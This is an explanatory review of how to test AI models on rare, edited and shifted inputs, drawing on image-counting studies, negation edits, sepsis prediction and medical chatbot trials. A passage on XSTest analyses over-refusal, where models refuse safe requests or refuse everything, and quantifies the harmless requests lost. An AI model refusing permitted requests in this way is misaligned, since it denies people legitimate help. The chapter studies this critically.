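CheckList, a method for testing language models that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, is a more systematic way to give rare inputs their own scores. Developers list the abilities that a task requires, such as understanding negation or recognising names, and write tests for each. Some tests use simple items with an obvious answer. Others change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the name of a person in a review, or make a change that should push the answer in a known direction, such as adding a complaint. Each test has its own failure rate, so developers can see a weakness on rare inputs even when average accuracy is high.

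*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) criticizes CheckList for requiring developers to design their own tests, which may not include the ones their model would fail. The paper also notes that CheckList builds test items from templates, which limits their variety.

### Altered pictures of familiar objects

Some of the clearest recent results on borderline inputs come from models that answer questions about pictures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things. They gave dogs a fifth leg, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, removed stars from flags and took a row off a chessboard. Then they asked the models neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has. The 1,392 images also included optical illusions and grids in which one cell broke the pattern.

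"Vision Language Models are Biased" tested five leading models of early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. On the test images, most of which were altered versions of familiar pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers would have been right for the familiar version. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.1%. The overall average slightly overstates accuracy on altered images, because half of the optical illusions were unaltered. Excluding those lowers the average to about 13%.

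Vo and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they couldn't make out small details. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the part of a small model that processes images, and it could tell four-legged from five-legged animals 95.3% of the time. Given the same pictures, the complete model did no better than guessing and nearly always answered "four", so the information was available inside the model but didn't determine its answer. Removing the background from the pictures raised the five leading models' average accuracy to 38.1%.

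Random variation can't explain the failures either. When the researchers ran two of the models five times, each gave its most frequent answer more than 90% of the time. But some of the pictures are hard for people too. Under a time limit, they scored between about 45% and 96%, although they counted animal legs almost perfectly after two seconds.

Newer models have done better on this test, but unevenly. GPT-5 scored 30.7% in Vo's follow-up, with 84.7% on chess pieces and 4.8% on animals. AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that compiles benchmark scores, lists 83.6% for ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro. That figure is second-hand, and because the images have been public since 2025, developers could have trained on them or on similar ones. If the figure is accurate, we can infer little from the 2025 scores about how the best current models do on these particular pictures.

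A test with new pictures better shows how widespread the problem still is. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built 554 pairs of pictures, each with a normal version and a version with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. They kept most of the numbers small so that difficulty with counting wouldn't explain many errors. The 16 models tested included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both from 2026. Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 91.6% for the normal pictures and 49.5% for the altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. The open model Gemma 4 31B did best on the altered pictures, with 64.6%.

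On altered pictures, 77% of the wrong answers were the usual number. A model passes a pair only if it gets both the normal and the altered picture right, so the share of pairs it passes can't exceed its accuracy on altered pictures. Errors on normal pictures can make it fail at most 8.4% of the pairs. The average share of pairs that a model would pass must therefore lie between 41% and 50%, and the low consistency comes almost entirely from the altered pictures.

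Human accuracy was 98.9% and 97.5%, based on majority votes among 25 people. Voting removes most individual mistakes, so one person would probably score somewhat lower, but these results show that the pictures have clear answers.

Alzahrani's group switched off the models' reasoning for these results. With reasoning on, the four open models they tried gained only 3.8 points on average. The group didn't report that comparison for GPT-5.6 Luna or Sonnet 5, so the main scores may understate what those two can do in normal use. The altered pictures are also synthetic, although so are the normal ones.

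Edits lower accuracy much more in some subjects than in others. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tests three models from 2025 on original and edited pictures in five subjects. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the edits.

| Area | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 97.1 → 57.7 | 88.8 → 62.3 | 99.6 → 31.9 |
| Counting | 93.2 → 15.1 | 84.1 → 19.5 | 88.3 → 14.8 |
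| Fashion | 67.8 → 44.3 | 55.5 → 42.6 | 67.9 → 32.5 |
| Industry | 72.6 → 85.1 | 77.7 → 67.3 | 93.4 → 51.7 |
| Medical | 60.8 → 31.5 | 47.6 → 41.5 | 57.2 → 27.2 |

All three models counted poorly after the edits, but GPT-5 did better on the edited industrial pictures than on the originals. On the medical pictures, the models often gave wrong answers even before the edits, so a habit of expecting the usual picture can't fully explain their low scores afterwards.

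### Edited arithmetic problems and instructions

Text models have a similar weakness with negation, though in arithmetic it is much smaller. Otmakhova and colleagues used GPT-4o to make small edits to school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and to instructions from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows requirements such as using two bullet points. Some negation edits changed the correct answer or the required output, while the other edits, such as misspellings, synonyms and a more casual style, did not. The researchers checked the edited items themselves and made about 100 for each kind of edit.

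The reported measure is the share of pairs in which the model gets exactly one of the two items right, or $p + q - 2C$ in the notation of the previous section. A model that gets both items wrong every time would score zero, the best possible score, so the measure shows sensitivity to edits, not ability. The columns for other edits show averages over the remaining 12 kinds.

| Model | Arithmetic, negation | Arithmetic, other edits | Instructions, negation | Instructions, other edits |
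|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7% | 1.2% | 23% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9% | 1.4% | 23% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 1.9% | 24% | 9.7% |
| Claude 3.5 | 15% | 1.7% | 22% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 18% | 4.4% | 24% | 11.2% |

Negation affected every model much more than the other edits did, which serve as a control. GPT-5 was the most stable on arithmetic, but its 7% rate comes from 100 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

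Otmakhova's group interpret the arithmetic results as a sign of memorisation. The scores alone can't establish this, because they don't show whether the models repeated the original answer or made a different mistake. Adding a "not" to a word problem can also make it awkward to read, and the paper reports no human scores on the edited problems.

Larger models handled most edits better but improved little on negation. On arithmetic, the average for edits other than negation fell from 9.8% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to 3.1% with the 70-billion-parameter one, while the figure for negation fell only from 22% to 17%. The 405-billion-parameter model did no better than the 70-billion-parameter one.

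### When the right option becomes "none of these"

Another edit replaces the correct option in a multiple-choice question with "none of these". To answer correctly, a model has to reject every other option and can no longer just pick the one that looks most familiar.

Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, made this change to four benchmarks and tested 12 older open models of up to about 14 billion parameters. On three of the benchmarks, including MMLU, the change lowered accuracy more than any other edit they tried. This suggests that the models had been matching familiar answers without the knowledge to rule out the alternatives.

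But the edit also changes the format, and a model may tend to choose or avoid "none of these" regardless of the question. A model that never chose it would get every edited question wrong, even if it knew the relevant medicine or law. Kodavali and Singh's other results suggest that such tendencies matter. When they replaced a wrong option with the phrase, most models did slightly better on the same three benchmarks, as if the models were ignoring it and choosing among fewer options.

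On the fourth benchmark, MUSR, which consists of long reasoning puzzles, the results were reversed. Accuracy rose when "none of these" was right and fell when it was wrong. Kodavali and Singh found that models tended to choose the phrase when a question had only two or three options. The higher score doesn't show that removing the right answer improved the models' reasoning, so the lower scores on the other benchmarks don't show a lack of knowledge either.

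Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the model the same questions without any options. If it answers correctly in its own words but doesn't choose "none of these" when the right answer is missing from the list, the format is the problem. If it can't answer correctly, its original score probably depended on recognising the right option. People should take the edited test too, since rejecting every option is also harder for them.

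### Testing both sides of the line

A test made up only of altered items rewards a model for avoiding the usual answer, as the optical illusions in Vo's study show. The original Ebbinghaus illusion has two circles of equal size that look unequal because of the circles around them, and the altered version makes the two circles different sizes. Across all the illusions, GPT-4.1 got 92.2% of the originals and 5.1% of the altered versions right, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 42.7% and 65.9%. Sonnet looks far better on the altered versions alone, but on both together GPT-4.1 scored 48.6% and Sonnet 54.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

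Hints can also make accuracy misleading. Vo and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 examples of normal and five-legged animals and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its accuracy on altered animals rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. But that hint lets a model rule out the usual number without looking at the picture. The gain would be stronger evidence that the model uses the picture if the test also included normal animals with the same hint, which would be false for them.

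Refusing every request is the safety-testing equivalent of always choosing the unusual answer. A model that does this gets a perfect score on a test of harmful requests but is useless. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, includes both 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. For instance, a model that reacts to the word "kill" may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which is a safe request because it means stopping a computer program.

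A model that refused every prompt would respond correctly to 200 of the 450, or 44%, and a model that answered every prompt would respond correctly to the other 250, or 56%. These totals depend only on how many prompts of each kind the test's makers wrote. Scoring safe and unsafe prompts separately would expose either policy. Scoring the prompts as contrast sets would also work, since neither policy could pass a set that contained both a safe and an unsafe prompt.

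### From failures on a test to failures in use

To get from a failure rate on borderline items to the consequences in use, we need to know how common each kind of input is, which a contrast set doesn't measure, and how much harm an error on it does. Let $g_k$ be the share of requests of kind $k$, $a_k$ the model's accuracy on them and $h_k$ the harm from one error. The expected harm per request is

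$$H = \sum_k g_k\,(1 - a_k)\,h_k .$$

Ranking models by plain accuracy means assuming that each $g_k$ equals that kind's share of the test set and that every error is equally harmful. Either assumption can change which model looks better.

Take two imaginary models for detecting pneumothorax. Model A finds 95% of cases with a drain and 60% of those without one. Model B finds 85% of both. In a test set of 1,000 cases, 800 of which have a drain, the results would be:

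| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 880 (88%) | 850 (85%) |
| Missed, with drain | 40 | 120 |
| Missed, without drain | 80 | 30 |
| Harm, if an untreated miss counts 20 times as much | 1,640 | 720 |

Model A has the higher accuracy, but Model B does less than half as much harm. The factor of 20 is only an illustration. Model B is better whenever missing an untreated case is more than 1.6 times as bad as missing a treated one.

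Changing how common each type of case is can reverse the models' ranking, even if all errors count equally. A hospital would want such a tool mainly for new patients, most of whom have no drain yet. If only 10% of cases had a drain, Model A would find 63.5% of all cases and Model B would still find 85%.

When unsafe requests are rare, a model that wrongly refuses a small share of safe requests can still refuse many more harmless requests than it receives unsafe ones. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe and the model wrongly refuses 5% of safe requests, it will refuse about 50 harmless requests for every unsafe one it receives. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the unsafe request could cause, which accuracy doesn't measure.

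Hardly anyone photographs a five-legged dog, so even 2% accuracy on pictures of altered animals adds almost nothing to $H$ directly. These failures matter in use only if the same tendency causes errors on inputs that do occur, such as a photograph of a machine with a part missing. Alzahrani's test gives some support for this concern, since models gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of pictures with parts removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added. But GPT-5's results on edited pictures, 15% for counting and 85% for industrial subjects, show that a failure rate in one area can be a very poor guide to the rate in another. A factory that wants to use a model for inspection therefore has to test it on the kind of pictures it will inspect.

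To estimate how common a kind of input is, people have to sort a sample of real requests by kind. If a kind doesn't appear in 3,000 randomly chosen requests, we can be 95% confident that its share is below about 0.1%. Even a share of 0.1% could still matter. If errors on these inputs were as likely as errors on other inputs but did 1,000 times as much harm, they would account for about half of the expected harm.

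### Edge cases with no test item nearby

Contrast sets can reveal some problems with rare inputs if a suitable pivot exists. For example, an expert could edit a chest X-ray to remove the signs of pneumothorax but leave the drain in place. A model that relied on the drain would still report pneumothorax and fail the set.

Small edits to existing items can't test how a model handles a disease that is missing from the collection. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging, describes an analysis of a 2019 international competition. The best algorithm's balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common diagnoses equal weight, was 82.0% on familiar data and 58.8% on data meant to reflect the variety that doctors see. Diagnoses absent from the training data were particularly difficult. Other differences between the two sets of images also contributed to the drop, so it doesn't measure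 the effect of the missing diagnoses alone.

An editor can change the colour or outline of an ordinary mole in a photograph, and the change may make it look cancerous. But editing won't produce a convincing example of a skin disease that the editor has never considered. To test a model on such a disease, someone has to collect cases of it. The review adds that a system that can't recognise an unfamiliar input may give a confident answer when it would be safer to defer to a doctor.

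## Changes of context between test and use

Benchmark questions usually arrive one at a time, with the relevant facts and little else. In use, a model may get the same question at the end of a long conversation, from someone who explains it badly, or in a hospital whose patients differ from those in the data. People call all of this "contextual shift", but the term runs together three changes that need different tests:

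- The context adds a fact that changes the correct answer. A contrast set can test this, because an editor can write the fact into an existing item.
- The context adds material that should make no difference. Testing this takes label-preserving edits.
- Different people use the model, or different inputs reach it. An editor can't reproduce this by changing test items, so testing it takes data from the place of use.

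### One added fact

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I have an ordinary headache and take no other medicines. Can I take ibuprofen?" The usual answer is yes, at the normal dose. If one detail changes and the person takes warfarin, the right answer is no, not without asking a doctor, because warfarin slows blood clotting and ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding. If the person instead takes only a vitamin D tablet, the answer is yes again.

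A model that always answers yes gets the first and third versions right, and a model that gives a warning whenever people mention taking something gets the first and second right. Each scores 67%, but neither gets the whole set right. If hardly anyone in an ordinary test set takes warfarin, the model that always answers yes will score very high on it.

The negation edits to school arithmetic and the pictures of five-legged dogs described above are tests of this kind.

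### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians use "dataset shift" for any difference between the data distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on. For an input $x$ and its correct answer $y$, the joint distribution can be split in two ways, $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and the forms of shift differ in which factor changes.

- In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$ doesn't. Nurses wrote the test descriptions, for example, but patients write the ones in use. Any particular description still has the same correct answer.
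- In label shift, $p(y)$ changes but $p(x \mid y)$ doesn't. In a bad winter, the share of urgent cases might triple, although each urgent case looks like the earlier ones.
- In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes. A new infection starts to spread, and a fever with a rash, which doctors used to treat as routine, now counts as urgent.

Concept shift does the most damage to a benchmark because the gold labels go out of date. A model with a perfect score would then give wrong answers in use.

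Whether a change counts as concept shift depends on what the input includes. The right answer to "Which number do I call for an ambulance?" is 999 in Britain and 000 in Australia, so moving a chatbot from one country to the other changes the right answer to an identical question, which is concept shift. If users state their country, the British and Australian questions are different inputs, and an editor could put both in a contrast set. A contrast set can therefore test whether a model uses the country when it is stated, but not how the model handles an underspecified request that leaves it out.

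Adding irrelevant text before a question is a covariate shift, and so is having patients write the questions instead of nurses. Researchers can generate irrelevant text themselves, but they have to collect patients' questions.

### Meaningless text before the question

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put meaningless text, which shouldn't affect the answers, in front of benchmark questions. They generated random strings of three to eight letters, removed any that were common English words, and joined the rest into ten texts of 10,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word).

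The questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions; Humanity's Last Exam, which has very difficult expert questions; and SimpleQA Verified, which asks for single facts. The researchers used 190 questions from GPQA and 500 from each of the others. Eight models each answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of the ten added texts.

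Let $s_{i0}$ be the probability that a model gets question $i$ right on its own, and $s_{ij}$ the probability when text $j$ comes first. With $M$ texts, the average effect on that question is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}.$$

The usual way to measure robustness is to average $\Delta_i$ over all $N$ questions, but then gains and losses cancel. Zhang's group therefore added two measures. Instability ignores the direction of each change:

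$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|.$$

Worst-tail degradation is the average fall in accuracy over the tenth of the questions where accuracy falls most. If accuracy falls by 30 points on one question out of ten, rises by 30 on another and stays the same on the rest, the average change is zero, but instability is 6 points and worst-tail degradation is 30.

Both measures are above zero even for a model that the added text doesn't affect. With 20 runs in each condition, a model's accuracy on a question it gets right half the time will typically differ by about 16 points between conditions by chance, and picking the worst tenth tends to select questions where chance lowered accuracy. To estimate this effect, the researchers drew both groups of answers from the runs without added text and calculated the measures again. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA, accuracy on the worst tenth of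 questions fell by 28.9 points, of which chance would have produced 16.8. The table gives the GPQA results after this correction, in percentage points except for accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Fall in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.3% | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
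| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0% | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 54.5% | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4% | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.5's average barely changed, but its accuracy on the worst tenth of the questions fell by 12.2 points. Across all four benchmarks, the average changed by less than four points in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The exceptions were Gemini's gain on GPQA and DeepSeek's 5.9-point loss on SimpleQA. On the worst tenth of three benchmarks, Mistral Large 3 lost about half or more of its correct answers. The effects on Humanity's Last Exam were mostly smaller, but the models got at most 13% of its questions right to begin with, so their accuracy could not fall far.

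The correction is only approximate. True instability can't be smaller than the size of the average change, yet the table lists an instability of 1.2 and an average change of −2.1 for gpt-oss-120b, so the correction must have removed too much there. Zhang and colleagues also tried a cleaner method. They picked the worst tenth of questions using half of the runs, then measured the fall on those questions in the other half. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA, the fall was 15.6 points (95% interval 6.9 to 24.4). The effect is real, but its size is uncertain because a tenth of GPQA is only 19 questions.

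#### Which questions change

Different models fail on different questions. On MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. On MMLU-Pro, the worst tenth of questions for one model also overlapped with the worst tenth for another only slightly more than random selections would. Noise doesn't explain this, because the changes in one half of a model's MMLU-Pro runs had an average correlation of 0.73 with those in the other half. The researchers calculate that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as at least 0.22. No single list of fragile questions would therefore work for every model, so developers have to find each model's weak spots separately.

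The added text tended to change a model's answers more when the model was already uncertain, meaning that it answered the question inconsistently without the text. The relationship was weak (a rank correlation of 0.21), and the answers did not shift in any particular direction.

Many of the errors are simple. GPT-5.4 had to choose the value of 22 / 2 + 9 from ten options. Without the added text, it first answered 19, then calculated 20 in its explanation and corrected itself. With the text, it also first answered 19, but then wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and kept its answer. On the MMLU-Pro questions where GPT-5.4 did much worse with the text, a language model classified 62% of the new errors as calculation slips. On SimpleQA, 96% were wrong facts.

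#### Reasoning and more natural text

The arithmetic example also suggests why reasoning might help. Zhang's group switched reasoning off where they could and otherwise used the lowest setting, so GPT-5.4 had to choose an option before working anything out. Even a little reasoning greatly reduced both measures for GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro. Asking GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, to think step by step cut the fall in its worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA. More reasoning didn't remove the problem, and raising the effort from medium to high didn't reduce the worst-tail measure any further for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. But people often use such models with reasoning on, so the main results probably overstate the instability they would see.

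Users rarely put 10,000 tokens of gibberish before a question, so the researchers also tested GPT-5.4 with random web pages and with a history of 20 unrelated questions and answers. Both also caused instability. The question history caused the most, and it is the most realistic context because it resembles an ordinary long chat. Even ten tokens of gibberish changed some answers.

Further training can make a model both more accurate and less stable. Google's open model Gemma 4 12B scored 58.5% on MMLU before its final training as an assistant and 78.5% afterwards, but the fall in its worst tenth also grew, from 24.5 to 40.7 points. Comparing the two versions on accuracy alone would miss this larger fall.

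For most of the models, the score on clean questions was a good predictor of the score with irrelevant text added, so these results don't show that benchmark accuracy overstates average accuracy. But a model's result on a particular clean question was a poor guide to its result on the same question with the text added. A company that checks its 50 most important questions in a fresh chat, for instance, can't assume that the model will still answer them correctly in the middle of a long one. Because the errors shift to different questions without becoming more common, detecting the shift requires running each question repeatedly in both settings.

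### Reassurance and normal test results

In medicine, it can be hard to say which details of a patient's context should not change the recommendation. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Doctors wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with symptoms only and one with added findings such as blood tests. The tool chose among four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to an emergency department. The researchers ran each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms.

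In borderline scenarios, where doctors considered two neighbouring levels acceptable, the tool's recommendation shifted in 3.3% of responses without such reassurance and 13.3% with it. According to the abstract, most shifts were towards less urgent care, but the count was only 21 of 40. Of the 32 shifts that followed reassurance, 30 stayed within the acceptable range. In the clear-cut scenarios, reassurance had no significant effect. So the tool responds to reassurance, which it should probably ignore, mainly where the choice matters least.

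Adding normal blood results had a far more worrying effect in one scenario about a patient with suicidal thoughts. All 16 responses included a banner linking to a crisis line when the message contained only symptoms, but none of the 16 did when it also listed normal blood results. Normal blood results have no bearing on the risk of suicide, so this is a clear failure on a label-preserving edit.

Another pair is harder to judge. A 24-year-old has a sore throat and a slight fever, and the doctors judged that the patient should stay at home, with or without test results. Given only the symptoms, the tool recommended seeing a doctor in 13 of 16 responses, often to check for a streptococcal infection. Given a negative test for that infection, it recommended staying at home every time. Ramaswamy and colleagues count the 13 responses as errors, but a negative test makes a bacterial infection less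 likely, so it is reasonable for the advice to depend on the result. A test's makers need to check that an added fact is irrelevant before they call the edit label-preserving.

The study's best-known result is that the tool recommended too little urgency in 52% of responses to emergencies (33 of 64). The 64 responses come from only two scenarios, and 28 of the 33 errors concern the same asthma attack. The tool never made this mistake in four textbook emergencies, such as a stroke. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate for emergencies in general.

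### A sepsis model in different hospitals

Doshi-Velez and Glassman's *Contextual Evaluation of AI* gives a simple example of testing a system where it will be used. Before developers take a system that reads handwritten digits to a new country, they can test it on digits written by people there. Hospitals can do the same with software that predicts illness. When they tested a widely used sepsis model this way, the results were often bad.

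Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers, including a group at the University of Michigan in 2021, then tested it on their own patients. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the AUCs in such tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

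One likely reason, which Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) mention in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the orders are a clue like the chest drains that helped a model "find" collapsed lungs that someone had already treated.

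In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong's group tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same visits. For each health system, the researchers set the alert threshold so that the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

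| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits without sepsis that triggered an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alerted visits that did have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The thresholds show that a result from one hospital may mean little in another. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, because it needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60%.

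The table can also separate label shift from other changes. Let $\pi$ be the share of visits with sepsis, $s$ the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert, and $f$ the share of other visits that do. The share of alerted visits with sepsis is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With Oregon's figures, this gives about 25%, which matches the table apart from rounding. If the only difference at MetroHealth were its lower rate of sepsis, $s$ and $f$ would stay the same and the result would be 8%. The actual figure was 20%, because the model raised far fewer false alarms there. Label shift alone can't change the AUC, since AUC compares scores within pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. So either the patients or the separately tuned models must have differed in other ways. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital is easier to predict, and it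 was more common at Emory and MetroHealth.

Even these local figures leave out some patients. Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

Using a model can also change the data it is tested on. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt doctors to order them, which would make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the new model came into use, so this effect was probably small.

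Epic's own tests of the second version had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Those results predicted the general level of performance fairly well, but not the differences between hospitals. Local tuning may explain the improvement over the original model, but Epic also changed the type of model and addressed other faults, and the study did not test an untuned version for comparison.

### Chatbots with members of the public

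A hospital can check a sepsis score against what later happened to its patients. Doshi-Velez and Glassman argue that this approach doesn't work for language models, because nobody can describe in advance all the documents people will want summarised, and what counts as a good summary depends on who is asking. In their view, tests before release can reveal problems but can't justify confidence. Gardner's group say much the same of contrast sets. Doshi-Velez and Glassman propose designing systems so that users can check each output as they work.

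Users need to be able to recognise a good answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, led from Oxford, that tested whether they can. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted health website. The trial ran from August to October 2024, so the models it tested are now old.

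The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which GPT-4o played the patient.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used their normal sources did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing the level of care, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

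The transcripts show that correct answers were lost at two stages. On average, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, some 26 percentage points below their score when tested alone. The score for people's final answers was at least another 34 points lower.

The first loss occurred partly because people left out information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Another model gave a British participant part of an American phone number and Australia's emergency number in the same conversation.

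The second loss is relevant to the proposal that users should check outputs themselves. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. They therefore did little better than if they had chosen from the models' suggestions at random. Naming fewer conditions also lowered their scores, because one match was enough for a correct answer. Doshi-Velez and Glassman have in mind tasks such as summarising and finding ideas, where users know best what they need, but people ask for a diagnosis when they lack the knowledge to judge it.

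#### What the benchmarks missed

Bean and colleagues compared the trial with MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, using 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios. For every combination of model and scenario, the model's MedQA score was higher than the share of participants who named a relevant condition with its help. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on MedQA, but fewer than 20% of participants named a relevant condition. The two measures were also largely uncorrelated, but the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship because it covered only ten scenarios, one of which had only six exam questions.

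Simulated patients didn't solve the problem. In 26 of 30 combinations, they chose the right level of care either in all ten conversations or in none, whereas real people's choices varied. Their success at naming conditions had no visible relationship to the participants' success. A benchmark with a simulated user therefore tests the model in conversation, but not with the people who will use it.

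The scenarios were new, and the models named a relevant condition in nearly all of them, so the drop from 94.9% doesn't mean that MedQA overstated their medical knowledge. MedQA doesn't test whether a model can get the necessary facts from a patient and present its advice so that the patient follows it. But the models alone chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time, so much of the failure on that task was present before any user was involved. The participants were imagining their symptoms, and people who are really ill might describe them better or worse.

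*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) similarly concludes that exam questions test a model only after someone has turned a patient's story into a clear question. Doctors do much of their work before that point. The paper cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final one in 66 cases.

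Medical training doesn't guarantee good results with a model either. The 2026 paper *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* says that advanced models match or exceed doctors on kidney medicine exams, but that there is only limited and mixed evidence that they improve doctors' diagnoses in realistic settings.

Newer models and better-designed conversations may improve results with the public. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of design with 802 American adults who used the Google Health app. Some talked to a chatbot that followed a set procedure of asking about their situation, explaining what to expect from their appointment and helping them list questions for the doctor. Others used the same language model with minimal instructions.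 The structured chatbot's responses fitted the patient's health context in 98.9% of cases, a rate 8.5% higher than the minimally instructed model's.

This trial didn't test diagnosis or compare people with a model working alone, so it can't show whether the gap in the Oxford trial has closed. But its two chatbots performed differently even though they used the same model, which would have had a single score on any medical benchmark. Clinicians' ratings of the conversations didn't correlate significantly with participants' ratings, so asking users whether a chatbot helped can't replace having experts check what it told them.

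## Ambiguous and underspecified requests

In the Oxford trial, members of the public often left out details that the chatbots needed. Benchmarks contain few incomplete requests like these, because benchmark makers want each item to have one correct answer. Three kinds of input don't fit that format.

An ambiguous input has several readings. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, give the example "Who played Annie?", which could refer to the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film version. An underspecified request leaves out a fact needed to answer it. When people ask how much money they will get if they sell a fund, their meaning is clear, but the amount depends on their tax status. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) study such requests in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*.

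Competent people may judge an item differently even when it is complete and clearly worded. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) showed 100 people a caption about a person gliding with a huge parachute as the sun rises, and asked whether it follows that the person is falling to safety. Fifty said yes, and fifty said the caption doesn't settle it.

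Ambiguity and missing information overlap, since adding a year to "Who played Annie?" would resolve its ambiguity. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates the two more practically, by whether people need to know the subject to notice that something is missing. Anyone can see that "Who won?" lacks something, but "Who played Annie?" looks complete to someone who has heard of only one of the films. The paper also treats a request with many correct answers, such as "Name a river," as unambiguous because everyone understands it the same way.

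### How benchmarks end up with one answer

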